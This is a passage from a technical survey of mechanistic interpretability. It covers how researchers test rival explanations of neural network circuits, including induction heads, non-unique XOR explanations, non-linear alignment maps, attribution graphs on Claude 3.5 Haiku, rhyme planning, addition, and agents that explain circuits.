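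Another 2025 study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, seems to support Olsson and colleagues. It tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences whose structure the models had to learn from the prompt. After the researchers set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models predicted tokens at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before but still better than chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

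The control with random heads shows that the damage doesn't come merely from removing that many heads. It doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because a random sample could easily miss most of the function vector heads, while the induction heads may include some of them. Zero ablation may also have caused some of the damage. The task matters too, because induction heads are well suited to learning which token follows which, but translating a new word requires more than that.

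*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still describes induction heads as particularly important for in-context learning, though its own results concern how these heads form in two-layer transformers trained on a minimal task. The two positions are compatible if "in-context learning" covers more than one ability. Induction heads could contribute most when a model continues a pattern of tokens, and function vector heads could contribute most when it has to infer a task from examples. A researcher could test this by running the same ablations, excluding the shared heads, on both kinds of task in the same model. If this explanation is right, ablating induction heads should reduce performance more on continuing patterns, and ablating function vector heads should reduce it more on inferring tasks.

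## When several explanations survive every test

The disputes over permutations and clock arithmetic progressed because the rival explanations predicted different results for some experiment. But several conflicting explanations can also pass all the tests researchers have. Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if, under its assumptions, enough data would single out one set of parameter values. If the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, for example, no amount of data can show whether they are 1 and 3 or 2 and 2.

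In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks by asking whether more than one can meet researchers' standards for validity. They count two explanations as conflicting if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

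### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try almost every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, they started with circuits, running every possible subgraph as a separate network and keeping the 85 that still answered perfectly. They then tried to describe every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. This involves choosing a cut-off, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and checking that the gates fit together from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

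In the other search, they started with an algorithm (a formula for XOR), looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results, and tested each group with interchange interventions. They tried only two formulas on this network. Both matched it perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the neurons. On another network of the same shape, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain length, and four fitted.

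One circuit from that other network has 24 valid descriptions, which differ even in how they describe a single neuron in the first hidden layer. The neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so different cut-offs give different descriptions of it.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One of them 1 | Between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
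| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) | NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) |

Other descriptions differ only on combinations of values that never occur. Suppose we read this neuron as NAND and its neighbour as NOR. Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is also 1, so the next layer never receives a NOR of 1 with a NAND of 0. A neuron in that layer could therefore be computing the OR of the two values or copying the NAND value, because both give the same output on every combination the network produces.

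The count of 45,500 probably overstates how much careful researchers would disagree. Someone who could describe the first neuron as counting the ones wouldn't have to choose between NAND and NOR. But some of the 24 descriptions differ in ways that matter. In one, a neuron in the second layer computes XOR and the output neuron copies it. In another, a different neuron computes the opposite of XOR and the output neuron reverses it. Swapping the activation of one of these neurons could help decide between them, but the search that began with circuits made no such swaps. Swaps alone don't solve the problem, though, because the search that began with algorithms used them and still found 159 placements.

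The number of explanations rose steeply when Méloux and colleagues made the hidden layers wider.

| Median number of explanations | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Search that began with circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Search that began with algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which no explanation was found. The circuit counts are also too low, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit description.

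Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which must do many things with the same weights, are more constrained than toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

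### Different circuits in trained language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can find several circuits for one task and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence: after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control set drawn from the whole vocabulary. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

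Circuits from different token-frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't by themselves show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Edges that ACDC found for only one band also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and the researchers could exchange internal activations between bands. Repeated searches on the same band also returned different circuits that did the same thing.

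A likely reason is that ACDC keeps only one of two edges that can compensate for each other, and a small difference in the tokens can determine which one it keeps. The researchers compare the extra edges to the by-products that Gould and Lewontin described in biology, because the edges result from the search rather than from the model adapting to token frequency.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after another. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two behaviours, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the Pythia models could still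 treat rare tokens differently in those ways.

When they kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the edges ACDC had chosen, the circuits' accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. The extra edges would have hidden which of the chosen edges were interchangeable.

Mahale's circuits for the indirect object task seem to show the opposite, since they were right on the same prompts hardly more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The two results may still be compatible. The 75 Pythia circuits all came from one method, while Mahale's came from many, and the smallest of Mahale's could hardly do the task, so there was little shared behaviour to detect.

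The studies also measured similarity differently. Two circuits could carry out the same computation and still fail on different prompts, because removing the rest of the network disturbs each circuit differently. They would differ by Mahale's measure, but might not by a test of whether edges transfer from one circuit to the other. A researcher could settle this by testing whether the edges and activations of Mahale's accurate, equal-sized circuits are interchangeable. If they aren't, the searches found different mechanisms, or different pieces of a larger one.

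### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but a different group might have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this possibility in models small enough for the available hardware, using groups of 12 neurons chosen for the study.

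Each question took two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and inserted them into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all.

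Across three models, the full group of neurons reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases. In those 28 cases, the smallest subset that could reverse it had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

These alternatives were more common when the model was unsure, as measured by its margin, the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate one. Two separate subsets were each enough in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and so calls this exploratory.

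Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons reverse the preference, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, reversing the preference takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, as in this example, so the pattern is weak evidence that uncertain models have more mechanisms available. The pattern does show that the number of alternatives depends on how large an effect the researcher requires.

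### Fitting any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention requires a way of finding an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Researchers often train a function called an alignment map to do this. It converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates without losing information. The researcher swaps the coordinates that are supposed to hold a variable, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

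Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test can't tell algorithms apart. If researchers may use any reversible map, then every algorithm that gives the same outputs as a network matches it perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
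- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. For example, they show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely produces different activations for every input.

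The indirect object task shows roughly how an unrestricted map can make a false hypothesis pass a test. Suppose a researcher believes the network stores which of two patterns the names follow. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the pattern is ABBA and the algorithm outputs the first name. In "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to", it is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second. Every prompt has its own activations, so an unrestricted map can assign the right pattern to each prompt even if the network never computes it. When the researcher changes the pattern from ABBA to ABAB, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. It can produce any activations that make the network answer "John", so the test succeeds whether or not the network uses the pattern.

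Sutter and colleagues tried this with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using small neural networks as non-linear maps. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. When they gave models of any size random weights, the alignment was perfect. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, and the evidence for them is experimental.

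They also followed the largest model through training. It began to do the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training began. Because that map scores almost perfectly whether or not the network has learned anything, its score is no evidence for the algorithm. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

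The scores came from test data not used to train the map, so the usual precaution against overfitting didn't reveal the problem. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may fail to find it. On another task, one algorithm that began by copying its first input scored about 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because the non-linear map was too small.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, because a linear map can't look up an arbitrary answer for each input. But the researcher must then assume that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. If a linear test fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the algorithm's variables non-linearly. If researchers allow more complex maps to avoid this ambiguity, they lose protection against false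 matches. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

Researchers who train probes had the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Both ideas could also apply to alignment maps.

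Linear maps can also give misleading results, as Makelov and colleagues showed for an MLP with random weights. Researchers should therefore report the score on a network with random weights, whatever kind of map they use.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about whether they are a problem. Some think a network uses only one mechanism and that an explanation should describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call the idealised account of a network's internal computation its ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. On their definition, an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the final output isn't enough.

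Their main argument comes from the philosophy of science. If successful scientific theories were far from the truth, it would be a miracle that they make so many accurate new predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that it would also be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activations layer by layer, and held up under interventions, without being approximately right. A practical argument also supports this view. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour in a new situation, and someone who relies on the wrong one will then predict the wrong behaviour.

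A network can run a single computation and still have many simplified descriptions. Thousands of descriptions fitted the activations of the XOR network, too many for the agreement to be a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter, because a logic gate predicts only whether an activation lies above a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. A stricter standard would eliminate many rivals, but it might also eliminate the favoured explanation, as the indirect object circuit's low scores under causal scrubbing suggest.

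A more relaxed view is that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Similarly, physicists don't need to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The developers of distributed alignment search defended their method partly by arguing that an explanation that supports prediction and manipulation is useful even if the intervention activates a dormant pathway.

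Sun and Toneva make this view precise by counting two interpretations as equivalent if they describe exactly the same models. Researchers can then ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first deciding how to write it down. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for the indirect object task, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the results to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

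But explanations of a network are rarely equivalent in the way the two versions of mechanics are. An OR gate and a gate that copies NAND give the same output whenever the XOR network runs without intervention, but their outputs would differ if an intervention set NOR to 1 and NAND to 0. Likewise, the rival rules for the indirect object task agree only on prompts that don't repeat "Mary". Anyone who calls two explanations equivalent therefore needs to say for which inputs and interventions.

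Another way to choose is to prefer the simpler explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, because a good explanation reproduces many observations from a short description. They discuss simplicity and other explanatory virtues in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. The best argument for preferring simplicity is that a short description is unlikely to fit a lot of data by accident. The proofs about permutation networks also favor simpler explanations.

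Simplicity may still not settle the choice. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. "Exactly one input is 1" is a short description of XOR, but a formula that uses only AND, OR and NOT is longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts the interpreter already has. A trained network may also be too irregular for a short explanation to describe it well. Redwood Research's account of induction heads improved when the researchers added exceptions for details such as quotation marks, which a preference for short explanations would have discouraged.

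Other researchers would judge explanations by how well they help people do something, such as find inputs on which a model fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since a rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much more exact one. Judging explanations by their usefulness lets people compare them without agreeing on what a mechanism is. Shlegeris came to prefer this approach after causal scrubbing gave him scores he couldn't interpret.

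An intervention can be useful even if the explanation that goes with it is wrong. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions, so zeroing the selected neurons would be a good way to weaken the model's answers. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that these neurons store facts about capitals. Tests of usefulness also need a comparison with chance, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, and they cover only the tasks that somebody tried.

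How much uniqueness matters depends on the researcher's goal. A claim that a head computes a particular variable is about the mechanism, so a rival explanation that fits equally well undermines it. A researcher who only wants to predict or steer the model on a known kind of input can accept several explanations, as long as they agree on that kind of input. In both cases, the researcher can report what all the surviving explanations have in common. For example, the 24 descriptions of the XOR circuit differ on which first-layer neuron is the NAND gate and which is the NOR gate, but all have one of each.

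## Testing circuit claims in large language models

Wang and colleagues' circuit used 26 of the network's 144 heads. In current models, researchers mostly build circuits from learned features, because a single head or neuron does many unrelated things. One explanation can involve hundreds of features chosen from millions, and it often applies to only one prompt. At this scale, some of the earlier tests become impossible and others hardly change.

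| Test | With a circuit of 300 features in a large model |
|---|---|
| Removing every subset of the circuit | Impossible, since there are about 10⁹⁰ subsets |
| Greedy search for missing parts | Expensive: 45,150 subsets, against 351 for 26 heads |
| Causal scrubbing | Practicable for fragments, because nobody can describe what every feature does |
| Proof of accuracy from the weights | Out of reach, because the worst-case errors add up |
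| Comparison with random components | Cheap: change random features by the same amount |
| Swaps from chosen donor prompts | Practicable for one claimed variable at a time |
| Prompts on which rival explanations disagree | As easy as before, and needs no access to the network's internals |

A researcher can therefore still test particular claims about a large model, but not whether the whole explanation is complete.

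### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features led to one output on one prompt, and how strongly each influenced the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

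The method starts with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer and of every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output, and E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both imitation errors and the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active per token.

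Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for an 18-layer model, using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. The replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of these prompts. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so they build a local version for each prompt, which keeps attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adds error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The error terms guarantee that the local version reproduces the original output exactly, so this match is no evidence for the explanation.

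With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

the activation of s times the weight connecting the two. If a "Texas" feature is active at 5 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, for example, the edge is 2. The error terms also appear as nodes, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them. Finally, a pruning step removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

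Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. The graph contained both routes. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin doesn't predict that answer, so this is good evidence that the two-step route matters.

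### Checking a graph against the real network

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same outputs as the original model by a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal values and measuring the effect on other features and the output. They chose the groups and labels before seeing the results of these interventions.

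Some of the agreement with the graph is still automatic, because the technique holds the MLP outputs at the values implied by the intervention until a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effects must match the graph. Only later features and the output can differ from its predictions, so the researchers rely most on the output. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

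Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more broadly on the 18-layer model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real network. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph therefore predicts a feature's immediate effects more reliably than a long chain of effects.

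The fixed attention patterns cause a more basic problem. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the induction mechanism, which finds the earlier "Aunt" and attends to the word after it. A graph for the indirect object task would probably similarly link "Mary" in the prompt to "Mary" in the output and miss the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend.

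The graphs also omit features whose suppression matters, and on some prompts the error terms hide nearly all of the computation. For example, when a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from.

The labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 problems. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. Nobody can make such a plot for features about refusal or medicine, so similar mistakes would be harder to notice.

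Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

Outside researchers can now test such claims on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that Anthropic has released for making the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

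### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues considered two explanations. Haiku could improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a final word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it. They expected improvisation, so evidence of planning would count against their own hypothesis.

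The graph instead showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. The researchers then followed Platt's recommendation and looked for interventions for which the hypotheses predict different results. A third hypothesis worth including is that the model stores the rhyme sound early but chooses the word late.

| Intervention at the line break | Improvisation | Early sound, late word | Early word | Result |
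|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green" | Line doesn't end in "green" | Line doesn't end in "green" | Line ends in "green" | The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases |
| Suppress "rabbit" and let the model write the line | Middle of the line stays the same | Middle of the line stays the same | Middle leads to another word | The line became "His hunger was a powerful habit" |

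The 70% comes from adding "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. In the carrot poem, the researchers suppressed both planned words and added "green" at each position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Few poems would end in "green" by chance when the first line ends in "light" or "fall". The printed examples, such as "And all the world is wet and green", also make sense as sentences, so adding the word affected more than the end of the line.

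Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the experiment doesn't show that Haiku always plans. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may have improvised. Suppressing a feature that was already active is better evidence that the model plans unaided than adding one, which shows only that the model can use a plan placed at the line break. The detailed suppression results concern the carrot poem. It is also unclear how strictly the researchers counted successes. One of the "rabbit" lines they print as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may encode the animal more than the word.

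Nobody outside Anthropic can run these experiments on Haiku, and attempts to repeat them on open models have had mixed results. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported finding the planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the prompt ended at "And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. Jacopin suppressed the natural rhymes and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 × 10⁻⁸ except when the feature was added at the final position, where it reached 0.457.

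Improvisation also predicts that sharp peak, which looks like the result for Haiku. The model chooses the next word at the final position of the prompt, so even a model without a plan would respond there. In a revision of July 2026, Jacopin accepted that the site was not the same as Haiku's and that the line break had no causal effect in these models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) then had small open models compose 8,640 whole lines. An intervention at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but its influence disappeared within the line and never reached the rhyme. The peak also occurred at the position where adding any direction had the most effect, so a peak alone is weak evidence of planning. The models may be too small to plan, or their transcoders may not capture the plan.

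In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one word, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with another, such as "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. In most of the models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as it had rhymed with the original sound before the change.

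This could have a simpler explanation than planning. In every model the intervention worked on the last word of the first line, and it may have changed the model's record of that word. The model would then improvise a rhyme for "pain" because its record had the line ending in "pain". Someone could test this by applying the same intervention and asking the model to repeat the first line.

Maar and colleagues found evidence against pure improvisation. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to complete the rest. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words already made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that planning is universal, starting from 1 billion parameters. But only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to interventions at the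 line break, as Haiku had.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" instead of "a" before it. Among Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

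*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar trend with probes trained to predict the rhyme word. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3 models, the largest gap between the two positions rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Like other probing results, this doesn't show that the models use the information. The evidence for planning a specific word is strongest for Haiku and weak for models of 1 or 2 billion parameters.

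### How a language model adds

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how language models add two-digit numbers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and the correct answer gets the most combined support. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that a model represents numbers with a component for size and circular components with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together resemble a helix. They proposed that the model adds by a version of the Clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition.

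Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which does not match the traced graph.

A carrying program is therefore a fourth candidate, and *MIB* had already tested one on other models with inconclusive results. Some of the evidence from Haiku doesn't exclude it. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. They explain this by saying that the other path kept the tens digit. But 39 + 59 is also 98, so a program that carries would have given the same answer. (Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 and not the expected 92, and they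 warn against reading too much into such numbers.)

A different sum, such as 31 + 50 = 81, would distinguish a carrying program from parallel paths. If we changed only the model's information about the last digit of 31, from 1 to 9, a carrying program would compute 39 + 50 = 89. Parallel paths would still estimate about 81, so they would give 79, the nearest number ending in 9.

The heuristics, the parallel paths and the clock are harder to separate because they overlap. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues, and also show how the heuristics connect. They describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of Kantamneni and Tegmark's method. The three accounts could describe one mechanism at different levels.

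Finding features for particular pairs of digits doesn't favour the heuristics over the clock, either, because the form of the transcoder makes some such features necessary whichever algorithm the model uses. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a number that depends on the first operand plus a number that depends on the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But its inputs for these sums add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the wrong sums would also activate it. The transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step.

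The accounts differ on features that respond to sums beginning with 9 or with 95, which don't repeat at any regular interval and so don't fit naturally on a circle. A researcher could keep only the helix part of the number representations, record which sums the model then gets wrong, and separately ablate the irregular features in the intact model. If the model gets the same sums wrong both times, those features contribute something that the clock account omits. If ablating them changes nothing, the helix could explain nearly all of how the model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried a version of the first step, and the model kept much but not all of its performance.

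### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Testing rival hypotheses by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to give the work to language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HYVE. For each component of a given circuit, HYVE records activations and attention patterns, proposes a role, and writes down an intervention and the results that would support or refute the proposal. It then writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE has to propose another, taking the failed one into account.

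Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers whose mechanisms they knew, with 163 components in total. They ran it with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the written explanations, including their own. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores, and on a sample of 10 tasks these scores agreed well with human ratings.

| Language model running HYVE | Right category of role | Quality of the description (0 to 1) | Right account of the task | Code that ran without error |
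|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions of what a component does in its particular task were much less reliable. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Their failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, broken code or hypotheses they never resolved. The circuits were also small, averaging about two components. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly with Claude and 6 with GPT-5.4.

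Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object task because an agent could have learned the published circuit from its training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had examined this risk in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of six published circuits, including the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, and had to work out their roles. It agreed with the human explanations often enough to seem competitive, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one answer and could guess others from superficial clues.

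If an agent can recite the roles of the name movers and S-inhibition heads, it will report them whether or not the published explanation is right. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is then close to 1, and a hundred runs provide no more evidence than one. Running experiments doesn't remove the problem, since the agent may interpret the results in light of the answer it remembers. Haklay and colleagues' agent scored about the same as a model that received a fixed set of results instead of choosing its own experiments.

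Disagreement with the literature can be more informative than agreement. The published account of Pythia-160m's indirect object circuit describes head 2.6 as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

One proposal is to score explanations without a human answer key, by testing whether components that supposedly have the same role can replace each other. Another safeguard is to give an agent a question with no published answer. For example, it is still unknown whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a distance or an order, and an agent could design and run the experiment that decides it.
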